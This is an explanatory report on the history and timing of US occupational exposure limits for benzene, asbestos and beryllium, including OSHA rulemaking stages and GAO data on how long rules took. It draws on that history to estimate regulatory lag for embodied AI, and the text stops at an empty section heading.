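# How long workplace hazards have waited for binding exposure limits, and what that implies for governing embodied AI

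## What an exposure limit is and how a workplace rule is made

An occupational exposure limit is the maximum amount of a substance, or of a physical agent such as noise, that a worker may be exposed to over a stated time. John Howard's *Setting Occupational Exposure Limits* (2005) traces the idea to Germany in 1886. Limits have since spread through the industrial world, but many are only advisory. Getting from evidence of harm to an enforceable limit has often taken decades, though occasionally less than a year.

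That wait now matters for machines as well as chemicals. Embodied AI is AI that perceives, decides and acts through a physical machine, such as a mobile robot, a humanoid or a driverless car. Liu (2026) argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that the biggest risk of these machines is the delay between a measurable change in their deployment and an institutional response able to deal with its effects. Liu also concedes that the more general-purpose systems remain largely at the research, pilot or early commercial stage, so they have little regulatory history of their own. The longer history of workplace hazards can help estimate how long workers would wait for a binding rule on a robot hazard documented today. Any estimate has to start with what such a rule contains and who helps make it. The United States is the best place to look, because its agencies publish dated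 notices as they develop a rule.

### What the number states

One example is benzene, which evaporates easily, occurs in crude oil and petrol, and is used to make rubber, dyes and detergents. Enough of it damages the bone marrow and can cause acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Under the US rule now in force, the *Benzene* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, employers must keep the benzene in the air each employee breathes to no more than one part per million (1 ppm), averaged over eight hours. They must also keep it to no more than 5 ppm, averaged over any 15 minutes.

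The eight-hour figure is a time-weighted average, in which each concentration counts in proportion to the time the worker spends exposed to it. Howard explains that a daily average guards against harm that builds up over a working life of thirty or forty years, while a short-term limit guards against agents that can hurt someone quickly. Some substances also have a ceiling, which their concentration in the air should not exceed even for a moment.

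To work out the average, the employer multiplies each concentration by the hours spent in it, adds the results and divides by eight, the method set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). Take an invented shift at a chemical plant. A worker spends a quarter of an hour opening a tank, in air with 12 ppm of benzene, then three and three-quarter hours nearby at 0.8 ppm, then four hours in a control room at 0.25 ppm:

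(12 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.25 × 4) ÷ 8 = 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875 ppm

The shift's average of 0.875 ppm is below the eight-hour limit of 1 ppm, but the shift still breaks the rule because exposure during the 15 minutes at the tank was more than twice the short-term limit. The average is also above the rule's "action level" of 0.5 ppm. When the average is between the action level and the eight-hour limit, the employer must repeat the measurements at least once a year.

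How the employer measures exposure matters nearly as much as the limit itself. Air samples must come from the worker's breathing zone, and the law counts what the worker would have breathed in without a respirator, so an employer cannot comply simply by handing out masks. Employers must first use engineering controls and change working practices wherever feasible, then use respirators for the remaining exposure.

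The 1 ppm benzene rule does not cover oil and gas drilling, coke oven batteries or most of the distribution of petrol after it leaves the wholesale depot. For sectors outside the rule, an older limit of 10 ppm is still listed in OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits* tables.

### Three American numbers for one substance

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the part of the US Department of Labor that writes most workplace safety rules and sends inspectors to enforce them. Congress created it through the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. It covers private employers in every state, though states may run their own programs if these are at least as effective (Congressional Research Service, *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)*, 2024). OSHA's legally binding limit for a substance is the permissible exposure limit, or PEL. An inspector who finds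 more of the substance in the air than the PEL allows can issue a citation that carries a civil penalty.

The same 1970 law assigned research to a separate body, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which is part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. NIOSH studies hazards and sends OSHA recommended exposure limits, but it cannot impose them. ACGIH, a private association of industrial hygienists (the specialists who measure and control workplace hazards), publishes a third set of limits, called threshold limit values (TLVs). A TLV is the airborne concentration to which ACGIH believes nearly all workers can be exposed day after day for a working lifetime without ill effect.

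For benzene, the three are far apart. OSHA's *Benzene* data page lists the first two, and *The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists Reduces Its Threshold Limit Value* (Dodge, 2025) gives the third.

| Limit | Set by | Benzene, averaged over a shift | Legal force | What the body weighs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEL | OSHA | 1 ppm (8 hours) | Binding | Health risk, technical feasibility, economic feasibility |
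| Recommended exposure limit | NIOSH | 0.1 ppm (up to 10 hours) | None | Health effects, technical feasibility |
| TLV | ACGIH | 0.02 ppm (8 hours) | None | Health only |

A worker who breathes 0.5 ppm of benzene every shift is thus at half the legal limit and at twenty-five times the TLV.

The fifty-fold gap between the law and the TLV exists partly because the law has fallen behind. The PEL dates from 1987, whereas ACGIH cut its value from 0.5 to 0.02 ppm in December 2023, after newer studies of people suggested bone marrow damage at lower exposures than researchers had previously thought relevant. But the two bodies also set their limits on different grounds. ACGIH does not consider whether an industry can reach a number or afford to, and, as OSHA points out, ACGIH itself thinks nobody should turn its values into law without considering such things. A gap between a TLV and a PEL is therefore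 evidence that someone qualified thinks the law is too lax, but it is not enough to show that the regulator was slow.

A recommended exposure limit becomes law only when OSHA adopts it through a formal rule, which it has never done for most chemicals. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) reports limits for only about 470 substances, while companies were making or importing more than 7,600 chemicals in bulk.

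### From first notice to enforceable limit

OSHA's 2012 flow chart, *The Rulemaking Process*, allots a range of months to each stage of making a rule. From preliminary research to publication of the final rule, the stages add up to between a little over four years and eleven and a half years.

Work on a rule can begin with a petition, NIOSH research, inspectors' observations, or a study by OSHA staff. OSHA's *Rulemaking Process* page also lists lawsuits, requests from other agencies, and directions from the President. A petition could prompt work on a robot hazard just as it could on a solvent. At this stage OSHA has wide discretion over whether to act, and the usual remedy for people it turns down is to sue.

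The public process starts when OSHA publishes one of two notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, or sometimes with just an entry on the agency's twice-yearly regulatory agenda. In a request for information, OSHA asks whether it should regulate at all and, if so, roughly how. An advance notice of proposed rulemaking normally means that the agency already has several options and wants views on which to propose. None of these steps commits OSHA to anything. According to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, OSHA can end the process with a public announcement or by quietly ceasing to work on the rule.

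Outsiders can easily miss the second way, and changes of leadership make it more likely. Officials told GAO that the political appointees who run OSHA typically serve about three years and that new ones tend to bring new priorities. The average rule in GAO's count took more than seven years, so it had to last through the terms of two or three appointees.

Next OSHA meets with the people the rule would affect: employers' groups, workers' groups, and the private bodies that write technical standards. None of them can veto the rule, but employers have some influence over how quickly it is made. OSHA needs to see how a hazard arises in real workplaces, and it generally makes these research visits only where the employer agrees.

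OSHA uses what it learns on those visits in its analyses, which take up much of the work before a proposal. In the risk assessment, it estimates how much harm workers suffer at present exposures. In the technological feasibility analysis, it examines whether each affected industry has, or could develop, the means to comply, and in the economic one, whether the industry would stay profitable and competitive. OSHA has to cover every industry that uses the substance, usually with a team of about five people. If it wants to survey an industry, designing the questionnaire and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. Nobody outside the agency can halt the rule at this stage, but opponents can later challenge a weak analysis in court.

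If OSHA expects the rule to have a heavy impact on a substantial number of small businesses, a 1996 law requires it to convene a panel and hear from their representatives before proposing the rule. Only two other federal agencies have this requirement. The panel can advise OSHA but cannot block the rule. Officials estimated that the process takes about eight months, and told GAO that it duplicates the public hearings held later.

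The draft then goes to the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget reviews significant rules under a 1993 executive order. These include rules likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, according to a guide by The Pump Handle, a public-health blog. OSHA needs clearance before it can publish the draft, so this is the first point at which anyone outside the agency and its parent department can stop a rule outright.

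Once the proposed rule is cleared, OSHA publishes it and invites comments. It generally also holds a public hearing, which resembles a trial in some ways. An administrative law judge presides, the parties submit evidence, and the judge may let them cross-examine one another's witnesses. OSHA must consider all the comments and evidence it receives. Comments can lead OSHA to change the rule, though commenters cannot stop it. During the silica rulemaking, workers told OSHA they feared retaliation if employers learned that they were ill, and the final rule restricted what an examining clinician could report to the employer without the worker's permission.

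OSHA then revises its analyses and text, sends the rule through White House review a second time, and publishes it as final. It also sends a copy to Congress, which can still overturn the rule. OSHA published its ergonomics rule, on injuries from strain and repetitive movement, in November 2000, more than eight years after the rulemaking publicly began. Congress then struck it down by a joint resolution of disapproval.

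The last stage is judicial review, which anyone harmed by the rule may request within 60 days. GAO reports that OSHA officials described such suits as frequent. Judges look for substantial evidence behind the rule, a stricter test than most federal agencies face. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out a rule that had set or tightened limits for several hundred substances. OSHA first tried to lower the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm in the 1970s, but the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because the agency had not established that the old one left workers at significant risk. OSHA publicly restarted the process in July 1983, proposed a rule in December 1985 and published the final rule, again with a limit of 1 ppm, in September 1987.

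A final rule does not bind everyone on the day it is published. It has one effective date and often sets later dates for particular duties. The 1987 benzene rule gave employers 60 days from its effective date to complete their first measurements. It also initially exempted work in which the only exposure came from liquids containing up to 0.5 per cent benzene. That threshold fell to 0.3 per cent in September 1988 and to 0.1 per cent a year later, so the 1 ppm limit did not cover some workers until two years after OSHA published it.

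## When a hazard counts as documented and a limit as binding

The binding benzene limit could be dated to September 1987, when OSHA published the rule, or to two years later, when the exemption for mixtures containing little benzene was last narrowed. The start of the wait is harder to date, because evidence of harm builds up over decades and is spread among different people. For asbestos, the wait could be anything from one year to more than ninety, depending on the start date.

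### Five places to start the clock

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat. Manufacturers have woven it into cloth, mixed it into cement and wrapped it round pipes. Its dust scars the lungs (asbestosis) and causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen.

Case reports are usually the first evidence of a hazard. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* (Baur, 2018) reports that doctors published the first fatal case of asbestosis in 1914, that of a 35-year-old woman who worked in a German asbestos factory. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) dates the first American descriptions to 1918, when a radiology journal reported changes in the X-rays of 15 exposed people. In January 1928 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a warning about asbestosis, citing a case that the British pathologist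 W. E. Cooke had published the year before. Reports like these justified investigation, but nobody could have derived a limit from the evidence of 1914, because one death doesn't show how many other workers are ill or how much dust is too much.

A systematic study can supply some of what is missing because it compares many workers with different exposures. The first for asbestos appeared in 1930, covered British textile workers, and concluded that the dust caused asbestosis and that employers could prevent the disease. Britain issued regulations in 1931, but Järvholm and Burdorf (2024), in *Asbestos and disease*, point out that these applied only to certain asbestos manufacturers. They date the first British numerical standard, 2 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, to regulations of 1969. The lag after the 1930 study was therefore one year if measured to the first regulations and 39 years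 if measured to the first numerical standard.

Companies can know about a hazard before the science is published. Insurers in the United States and Canada were already refusing to cover asbestos workers in 1918, twelve years before the textile study, because they expected too many expensive claims. Dating a hazard from private knowledge is difficult, though, because outsiders tend to learn of it late. Baur notes that what the asbestos industry knew emerged gradually, as lawsuits forced companies to hand over documents, so the date can move earlier whenever another case brings out more documents. A robot manufacturer would hold the same kind of evidence if its logs included near misses that no inspector had seen.

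Animal experiments are of little use for deciding when the asbestos hazard was first documented, because illness among workers had already shown it. OSHA had been limiting asbestos dust for five years when NIOSH, in 1976, reviewed experiments in which animals developed cancer after breathing it for as little as one day. For beryllium, a light metal used in nuclear weapons and electronics, laboratory evidence that it could cause cancer emerged in the 1940s, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer did not list it as a human carcinogen until the 1990s. Counting from the animal evidence therefore gives a much longer lag for beryllium and cancer, and it assumes that regulators should have acted before anyone could show the same effect in people.

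The last possible starting point is an official recommendation. In 1938 the US Public Health Service suggested keeping asbestos dust below 5 million particles per cubic foot of air, a value its researchers called tentative. By 1942 seven states had turned that figure into law, and South Carolina had adopted a limit three times as high. Starting in 1938 is convenient because the date is clear and a public body had acknowledged the danger. But it makes the government look faster than it was, because it leaves out the time officials took to reach a view.

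The table gives the lag in years from each starting date to three possible end dates. The first column of results uses the state limits, which were in place by 1942 at the latest. The second uses OSHA's first asbestos limit, from May 1971. The third uses the limit of 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre that OSHA published in 1986, after estimating the cancer risk.

| Start of the clock | Date | To state limits (1942) | To first OSHA limit (1971) | To OSHA's 0.2 limit (1986) |
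|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published death, Germany | 1914 | 28 or less | 57 | 72 |
| First US case reports | 1918 | 24 or less | 53 | 68 |
| Private knowledge: insurers refuse cover | 1918 | 24 or less | 53 | 68 |
| Systematic study, Britain | 1930 | 12 or less | 41 | 56 |
| Official US guideline | 1938 | 4 or less | 33 | 48 |
| Animal evidence | No useful date | – | – | – |

All of these figures are correct, but each suits a different question. The year 1918 is a reasonable start for judging whether employers could have acted sooner, while 1930 is fairer for judging how slowly the government acted on published science. Irving Selikoff, the physician who did more than anyone to publicise asbestos disease in the United States, also counted from about 1930 when he complained to Congress in 1970 that a disease doctors had understood for four decades had still not gone away. OSHA set its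 first asbestos limit a year later, but counting from his testimony would measure only how fast Congress and a new agency moved once asbestos had become notorious.

A ban is another kind of end point. Denmark prohibited nearly all uses of asbestos in 1980, Germany followed in 1993, and a general ban took effect across the European Union in 2005, 91 years after the first published death. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a court threw out most of the ban in 1991, and the country still had no general ban in 2017. American consumption nevertheless fell from about 800,000 tons in 1973 to 4,600 tons in 2003. Treating a ban as the only end point would miss most of that decline.

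One substance may also need several clocks, because it can cause several diseases. The 1930 study documented asbestosis. Järvholm and Burdorf credit the solid evidence on lung cancer to studies by Richard Doll in the 1950s and by Selikoff and his colleagues in the 1960s. Among 632 American insulation workers, 45 died of lung cancer where researchers would have expected between six and seven. Yet the British limit of 1969 still rested on asbestosis alone. Its designers estimated that 1 per cent of workers would develop scarring after a cumulative exposure of 100 fibre-years, meaning the concentration multiplied by the years spent in it. They spread that over a working life of 50 years:

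100 fibre-years per cm³ ÷ 50 years = 2 fibres per cm³

The calculation was reasonable for asbestosis, the disease it addressed, but people were already objecting that a limit based on it would not protect workers from cancer. The wait for a binding limit could therefore be counted as ending in 1969 for asbestosis but continuing for cancer.

### How latency delays the evidence

Part of any long lag comes before the hazard is documented. Latency is the time between first exposure and the appearance of disease. Baur gives an average latency of about 38 years for asbestos cancers in Germany. At that average, a shipyard worker who first handled asbestos in 1942 and later developed cancer would have fallen ill around 1980.

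Latency can make a dangerous workplace look safe, especially in an industry that is hiring quickly, because most of the people available for study will have started recently and few of them will be ill yet. Lemen and Landrigan report that in the 1938 US Public Health Service study, most of the workers examined had been in the job for less than five years, and only 12 per cent for more than ten. Even so, three people had asbestosis after working below the suggested limit. During the Second World War, a survey of four naval shipyards found just three cases among pipe coverers and concluded that the work was safe below the same limit, but the great majority of the workers had less than five years' exposure.

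A limit based on such a study can last a long time. ACGIH adopted the 1938 figure in 1946 and kept it until 1968. Several federal rules for contractors and dockworkers also used it. Each adoption made the number look better established without adding any evidence from workers who had breathed the dust for thirty years.

Late disease is also harder to see because sick workers leave, so a survey of the current workforce misses them, and because doctors may attribute their symptoms to something else. The Center for Public Integrity's *OSHA rules on workplace toxics stalled* (2012) describes Bruce Revers, a machinist who worked around beryllium in California from 1983 to 1995. He learned that he had chronic beryllium disease only in 2009, after having his gall bladder removed. Glenn Bell, a machinist at a nuclear weapons plant, was treated for asthma for years before a doctor correctly diagnosed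 him in 1993.

Still, latency explains only part of the asbestos record. Researchers could have looked for disease in workers with long service, and some did. By 1935, a lack of visible disease was no longer the obstacle to setting a standard. A study that year of American asbestos textile workers found X-ray changes in 87 per cent of those with more than 15 years in the industry. The researchers thought that engineering controls could remove up to three-quarters of the dust, but that going further would cost too much and that it was not yet practicable to set a standard.

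Latency also delays proof that a rule has worked. Sweden banned most uses of asbestos in the early 1980s, but it took some 30 years before an analysis could show that men who started work after the ban had a lower risk of mesothelioma. By contrast, when a robot arm strikes someone, the injury and its cause are evident at once, although strain injuries from working at a machine's pace could take years to show.

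### Four places to stop it

Beryllium is the better test case for deciding when a lag ends, because US authorities used the same exposure figure for almost seventy years. Breathing a lot of beryllium can cause acute inflammation of the lungs. Much smaller amounts can cause chronic beryllium disease, in which the immune system reacts to the metal and permanently damages the lungs. The first clear account of the chronic disease was a 1946 report on workers who made fluorescent lamps.

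The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US nuclear weapons programme, needed beryllium and feared bad publicity about the illness it caused. Merril Eisenbud, an AEC industrial hygienist, took a taxi to the new Brookhaven Laboratory with a physician, Willard Machle. They knew the laboratory's designers would ask them for a limit, and during the ride they settled on 2 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of beryllium per cubic metre of air (2 µg/m³).

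The best-supported year is 1948, which *Beryllium's 'public relations problem'* (Michaels and Monforton) takes from Eisenbud's autobiography, though the Center for Public Integrity gives 1949. *The Beryllium Occupational Exposure Limit* (Borak, 2006) records that the AEC tentatively adopted the figure in 1949, after two years of study.

The number was only slightly less arbitrary than the story suggests. According to Borak, Eisenbud assumed that beryllium was about as toxic, atom for atom, as heavy metals such as lead and mercury. Their atoms weigh around 200 units and a beryllium atom weighs 9, so a given mass of beryllium contains roughly twenty times as many atoms. Dividing the heavy-metal limit by 20 gave about 5 µg/m³, and a safety margin brought it down to 2. The figure was not based on any study of exposed workers. An expert panel reviewed it every year until 1958 and left it unchanged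 each time.

The AEC's figure was binding on its own installations and contractors from 1949. For everyone else it was at most a published guideline. ACGIH formally adopted it as a TLV in 1959, and the American National Standards Institute put the same number in a consensus standard in 1970. In 1971 OSHA made 2 µg/m³ law across general industry, using a temporary power to adopt existing standards without a hearing. The lag from the 1946 report to a binding limit was three years for the AEC's contractors and 25 years for other workers.

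Limits with the same number could differ in strictness. The AEC had averaged exposure over three months, whereas ACGIH and OSHA averaged it over eight hours, so days of low exposure could not offset days of high exposure. The 1970 consensus standard counted only very small particles, and NIOSH estimated that this made it five to ten times as lenient.

Workplaces do not always meet a limit that is in force. Borak thinks that most facilities did not achieve the AEC's standard until 1960 or later, and they often exceeded it after that. Agencies also do not always enforce a limit as soon as it takes effect. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Beryllium*, published on 9 January 2017, replaced the 1971 limit with an eight-hour limit of 0.2 µg/m³, a tenth of the old value. Employers' duties were to begin one year after the rule took effect, but employers had two years to provide showers and changing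 rooms and three to install engineering controls.

The rule took effect in May 2017 instead of March. In June, under a new administration, OSHA proposed to keep the new limits for construction and shipyards but revoke the accompanying duties there, such as medical examinations, and said it would not enforce either sector's standard in the meantime. According to OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Beryllium and Beryllium Compounds in Construction and Shipyard Sectors* (2020), inspectors began enforcing the limits in those two sectors on 11 May 2018. In September 2019 the agency dropped its plan to revoke all the other duties, but postponed them for another year while it rewrote some of them. OSHA therefore began enforcing the shipyard limit sixteen months after issuing it in January 2017, and shipyard workers had no right to the medical examinations until 30 September 2020.

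| Possible end of the clock | Event | Date | Years since the 1946 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published guideline | ACGIH adopts 2 µg/m³ | 1959 | 13 |
| Limit in force | OSHA adopts 2 µg/m³ | 1971 | 25 |
| Stricter limit in force | OSHA's 0.2 µg/m³ takes effect | May 2017 | 71 |
| Stricter limit enforced in shipyards and construction | Inspectors begin enforcing it | May 2018 | 72 |
| Limit that protects | OSHA still finds significant risk at 0.2 µg/m³ | Not reached | – |

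The last row is the hardest to fill in. OSHA stated in the 2017 rule that significant risk remained at 0.2 µg/m³. It went no lower because it could not show that industry could technically comply with a lower limit. Health data at such low exposures are also limited. *Beryllium Exposure Data* (Rosenman, Reilly and colleagues, 2006) corrected figures from the team's study of beryllium workers and reported no disease or immune reaction in people exposed below 0.2 µg/m³, but that group had only three people.

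### When a binding limit hides a lag

Counting the wait for a beryllium law only up to 1971 gives 25 years, but leaves out the decades in which workers kept developing serious disease under that law. A limit that permits disease makes the problem look solved. It also means reformers must show that beryllium is dangerous at the exposures the law allows, not just that it is dangerous.

That was difficult, partly because the old limit had done some good. After 1949 the acute disease almost vanished and new chronic cases became much rarer. A national registry of beryllium disease, set up in 1952, appeared to confirm the success, but it also contained warnings. Michaels and Monforton report that by 1972 it listed at least 20 people with the chronic disease who had started work after 1949, and by 1975 at least 36. Michaels had directed the Energy Department's effort to write a stricter rule, so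 he was not a neutral observer, but the figures come from NIOSH and OSHA documents.

The cases did not show whether the limit of 2 µg/m³ was too high, because a worker hired after 1949 could have fallen ill in a plant that exceeded it. Borak makes this objection to several early reports of disease below the limit. In a Japanese series, for example, the researchers sampled air around the room instead of near workers' faces, which usually gives lower readings. The same workforce also had 27 cases of the acute disease, which occurs only at exposures far above 2 µg/m³. Poor compliance thus made the limit hard to criticize, since almost any case could be blamed on an unrecorded high exposure.

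In the late 1980s, a blood test for the immune reaction to beryllium ended the deadlock by letting researchers find affected workers before they had symptoms, in plants with much lower exposures. Public Citizen's *Petition to OSHA to Lower Occupational Exposure to Beryllium*, which the consumer group and a union filed in 2001, describes a ceramics plant where half of the air measurements were at or below 0.3 µg/m³. Nearly 6 per cent of the workers tested there had become sensitised, and some had the disease. In 1998 the head of OSHA wrote that the agency no longer believed its limit gave adequate protection.

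OSHA had tried to lower the limit long before, for a different reason. In October 1975 it proposed halving the limit to 1 µg/m³, citing studies in which beryllium caused cancer in animals. Beryllium producers opposed the proposal, as did the Departments of Defense and Energy, which worried about the supply of beryllium for weapons. OSHA never finished the rule. In 2000 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson publicly acknowledged that his department had worked with the industry to defeat it.

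OSHA's estimates for the 2017 rule give a rough idea of the harm done by leaving a failing limit in place. The agency estimated that the rule would eventually prevent 90 deaths and 46 new non-fatal cases of chronic beryllium disease a year. It warned that these benefits were very uncertain because they depended heavily on assumptions about dental workers.

### The British beryllium record

Britain recognised beryllium disease quickly but was slow to regulate it. *An Exploratory Study of Beryllium and UK Soft Touch Regulation* (Watterson and Beck, 2022) reconstructs this history from government archives. Doctors reported the first British death in 1948, of a physicist who had worked on fluorescent lamps. The following year the government added beryllium poisoning to its schedule of industrial diseases. Factory law already contained general duties to control harmful dust, but inspectors made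 little use of them.

In the late 1960s the trade association for makers of electronic valves and semiconductors asked for a code of practice on beryllium ceramics because it wanted to avoid prescriptive regulations. Officials agreed to keep trade unions out of the drafting, and the manufacturers pressed for "should" instead of "shall". The Factory Inspectorate issued the code in 1972. It described itself as "advisory only" and had "no legal sanction". It was still only a guideline, twenty-four years after the first reported death and a year after American workers got a binding limit.

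The British register recorded 49 cases of the chronic disease between 1945 and 1985, and 21 of those people had died of respiratory failure. Watterson and Beck believe that many more cases, including some at a Welsh ceramics factory, were never recorded. We cannot tell from the totals whether Britain did worse than the United States, because far fewer people in Britain worked with the metal.

At a beryllium works in Cardiff, according to Borak, only 0.5 per cent of more than 217,000 personal air samples taken between 1961 and 1997 exceeded 2 µg/m³. None of its 400 workers developed chronic disease from breathing the metal. At another British plant, where five workers did, 9 per cent of the surviving measurements from the 1950s were above that level, and the samplers used tended to understate what workers breathed. Cardiff's managers seem to have kept exposure low without a binding limit specific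 to beryllium, but this depended on the people running one factory, and workers elsewhere had no comparable assurance.

The British record also shows that a state can make a disease compensable long before it limits exposure to the cause. Germany likewise made asbestosis compensable in 1936, issued only non-binding advice on prevention in the early 1960s and set its first asbestos limit in 1973. Listing a disease for compensation is therefore good evidence that officials accepted the hazard, but it cannot mark the end of the wait for protection.

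### Total lag and rulemaking time

From here on, **total lag** means the time from a documented hazard to a binding limit, one that is in force and that an authority can enforce with penalties. Because the starting point is a choice, each figure needs to come with the kind of evidence it counts from and who held that evidence. Where a binding limit already exists, total lag runs from evidence of harm at exposures that limit allows until a stricter limit becomes binding. It ends then even if the new limit doesn't fully protect workers, since limits for beryllium and asbestos may never do so.

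**Rulemaking time** is the part of the total lag between an agency's first public step towards a rule and publication of the final rule. It excludes the years before the agency acts and any delay between publication and enforcement. An abandoned attempt, such as the 1975 beryllium proposal, adds to the total lag but not to the rulemaking time of the rule that eventually succeeds.

For the stricter beryllium limit, OSHA's first public step was an entry on its regulatory agenda in April 1998. Counting from the registry cases known by 1975, and rounding to whole years, the parts add up as follows:

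23 years before the successful rulemaking + 19 years of rulemaking + 1 year until enforcement = 43 years of total lag

Someone who accepts Borak's doubts about the early cases could instead count the lag from OSHA's admission in 1998, which shortens the total to about 20 years but leaves the rulemaking time at 19 years.

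## How long rules have taken

Rulemaking time is easier to compare across hazards than total lag, because agencies publish dated notices of both their first public step and their final rule. The best collection of these dates is in GAO's 2012 study of 58 significant OSHA standards finished between 1981 and 2010. These standards took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months. The average excludes rules OSHA never finished and any time before its first public step, so workers have usually waited a good deal longer for protection.

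### Fifty-eight finished rules

GAO's analysts searched for every final rule OSHA had published in those thirty years. They kept new standards and substantive updates that OSHA had treated as important, and dropped technical amendments and administrative rules such as those on record-keeping. They began with 1981 because several of the laws and court decisions that shape OSHA's procedure took effect in 1980 or later. Most of the 58 standards contain no exposure limit, because 35 are safety rules, on dangers such as falls and collapsing trenches, and 23 are health rules, on dangers such as chemicals and noise.

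For each rule, the analysts recorded the dates of "initiation", proposal and final publication. Initiation was the day OSHA published a request for information or an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. If the final rule mentioned neither, the analysts used the day the subject first appeared on OSHA's regulatory agenda. OSHA staff confirmed the dates.

| Rules finished in | Number | Average months, initiation to final rule | Average months, proposal to final rule |
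|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
| Whole period, including one rule from 2010 | 58 | 93 | 39 |

On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposed rule for public comment. In an extreme case, OSHA opened its rule on respirators in May 1982, proposed it in November 1994 and finished it a little over three years later. A rule could be slow even when the parties agreed on it. Silverstein (2012), a former policy director at OSHA, recalls in *Testimony of Michael Silverstein, MD, MPH* that everyone negotiating a new rule on cranes had agreed on it by 2004, six years before OSHA issued it.

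The rules took between 15 months and 19 years each. The quickest was a 1989 update of several hundred exposure limits, which a court threw out in 1992. The slowest, on scaffolds at construction sites, took from July 1977 to August 1996. Sixteen of the 58 rules took more than ten years.

The decade averages rise and then fall, and the analysts found no clear trend in them. They also could not determine why rules finished in the 1990s had taken so much longer. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* (2012) reported that Revae Moran, who directed the study, told senators her team could not always tell why a rule had taken so long. The drop in the number of rules, which the averages don't show, was clearer. OSHA finished 47 of the 58 rules before 2000 and only 11 in the next eleven years.

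OSHA was faster in its first decade, at least on some major hazards. According to Silverstein, it adopted its rules on asbestos, coke oven emissions, arsenic, cotton dust and lead within one to four years each. All of these rules came before the period the table covers.

### Safety rules, health rules and the typical case

Safety rules took 8.5 years on average and health rules about 6.3, although several experts had told GAO that health rules are harder to issue. The analysts offered timetables set by Congress or the courts as a partial explanation. Six of the 23 health rules had such timetables, compared with three of the 35 safety rules, and rules with them took roughly half as long as the others.

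Another part of the gap comes from how the analysts chose the sample. They selected rules by the date OSHA finished them, so a rule begun in the mid-1970s is on the list only if it was still unfinished in 1981, which leaves out the quick ones. Ten of the safety rules but only two of the health rules had started before 1981, and those ten safety rules took about 13 years on average. For rules that OSHA started in 1981 or later, the listed dates give similar averages of about seven years for safety and six for health.

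Averages also hide how uneven the durations are. These are the 23 health rules in order, in years:

1.3, 1.8, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 3.4, 3.8, 4.1, 4.2, 4.8, **5.2**, 5.9, 6.5, 8.0, 8.3, 8.8, 8.9, 9.3, 10.2, 12.6, 12.8, 15.7

The median, the twelfth of the 23, is the cadmium rule at 5.2 years. The mean is higher:

145.4 years ÷ 23 rules = 6.3 years

The two differ because a few very slow rules raise the mean. The four slowest, on methylene chloride, hexavalent chromium, butadiene and respirators, account for 51 of the 145 years. Without them the mean would be just under five years. About five years is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for a typical health rule that OSHA does finish, though roughly one in six took more than ten.

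### What the averages leave out

The count starts with a public notice, so it excludes any time OSHA knew about a hazard before then. OSHA's flow chart allows one to three years for preliminary work and the decision whether to make a rule, and some of that can precede any notice. The count also excludes the earlier years in which researchers were documenting the hazard. The average therefore understates the total delay. It can also overstate the time OSHA spent working on a rule, because the agency sometimes puts a subject on its agenda and leaves it alone for years, or stops and restarts.

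Restarts can make a rule look faster than it was. The benzene rule is listed at 4.2 years because the count starts in July 1983, although OSHA had first tried to impose the same limit in the 1970s. Asbestos appears on the list three times, at 2.6, 5.9 and 6.5 years, but each entry measures one revision rather than how long asbestos workers waited.

The count stops at publication, before employers have to comply, which also makes the average too short. The list includes two health rules that did not last, the 1989 update and the ergonomics rule that Congress struck down. In the data, the wait for each ends at publication, even though workers were still waiting for a lasting rule.

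Leaving out unfinished rules probably distorts the average more. When the study appeared, OSHA staff had been working on silica since 1997, on beryllium since 2000 and on walking and working surfaces since 2003, but the study counted none of that time. A 2011 Public Citizen report, described in Safety+Health's *‘Layers’ weigh down OSHA* (2011), found delays of 4 to 31 years in five proposed standards. Statisticians call such durations censored, meaning that the final length is unknown but is at least the time already elapsed. Excluding them biases an average down, because the slowest rules are the most likely to be unfinished.

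The two health rules on that list show how large the effect can be. Counting from the year its staff started work, OSHA took about 19 years over silica, which it finished in 2016, and about 17 over beryllium, which it finished in 2017. (The 19 years given earlier for beryllium run from its first agenda entry, in 1998.) Adding just these two to the 23 health rules gives:

(145.4 + 19 + 17) ÷ 25 = 7.3 years

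The mean rises by about a year. The median moves less, from 5.2 to 5.9 years.

People can die from a hazard while the rule on it is unfinished. In 2006 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reviewed nearly 300 combustible dust fires and explosions that had killed 119 workers, and recommended that OSHA write a rule. Two years later a sugar dust explosion at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, killed 14 more. Silverstein was still asking for the rule in 2012.

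Hazards that OSHA never takes up, including most of the thousands of industrial chemicals for which it has no limit, have no starting date and so no duration to average. The 93-month average therefore covers only rules that OSHA both started and finished, and doesn't measure how likely it was to do either. The expected wait for a newly documented hazard is longer, perhaps much longer.

Slow rules left over from the 1970s raise the average, especially the average for safety rules. State rules can also protect some workers long before federal ones do. New Jersey banned the dry cutting and grinding of masonry in 2004, twelve years before OSHA finished its silica rule, and California issued its own dust controls in 2008. The analysts deliberately left state rules out, so the federal dates can overstate the wait for workers in those states. But most of the omissions make the average too short,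 so 93 months looks more like a lower bound on the usual total lag than a forecast of it.

### Other agencies and later counts

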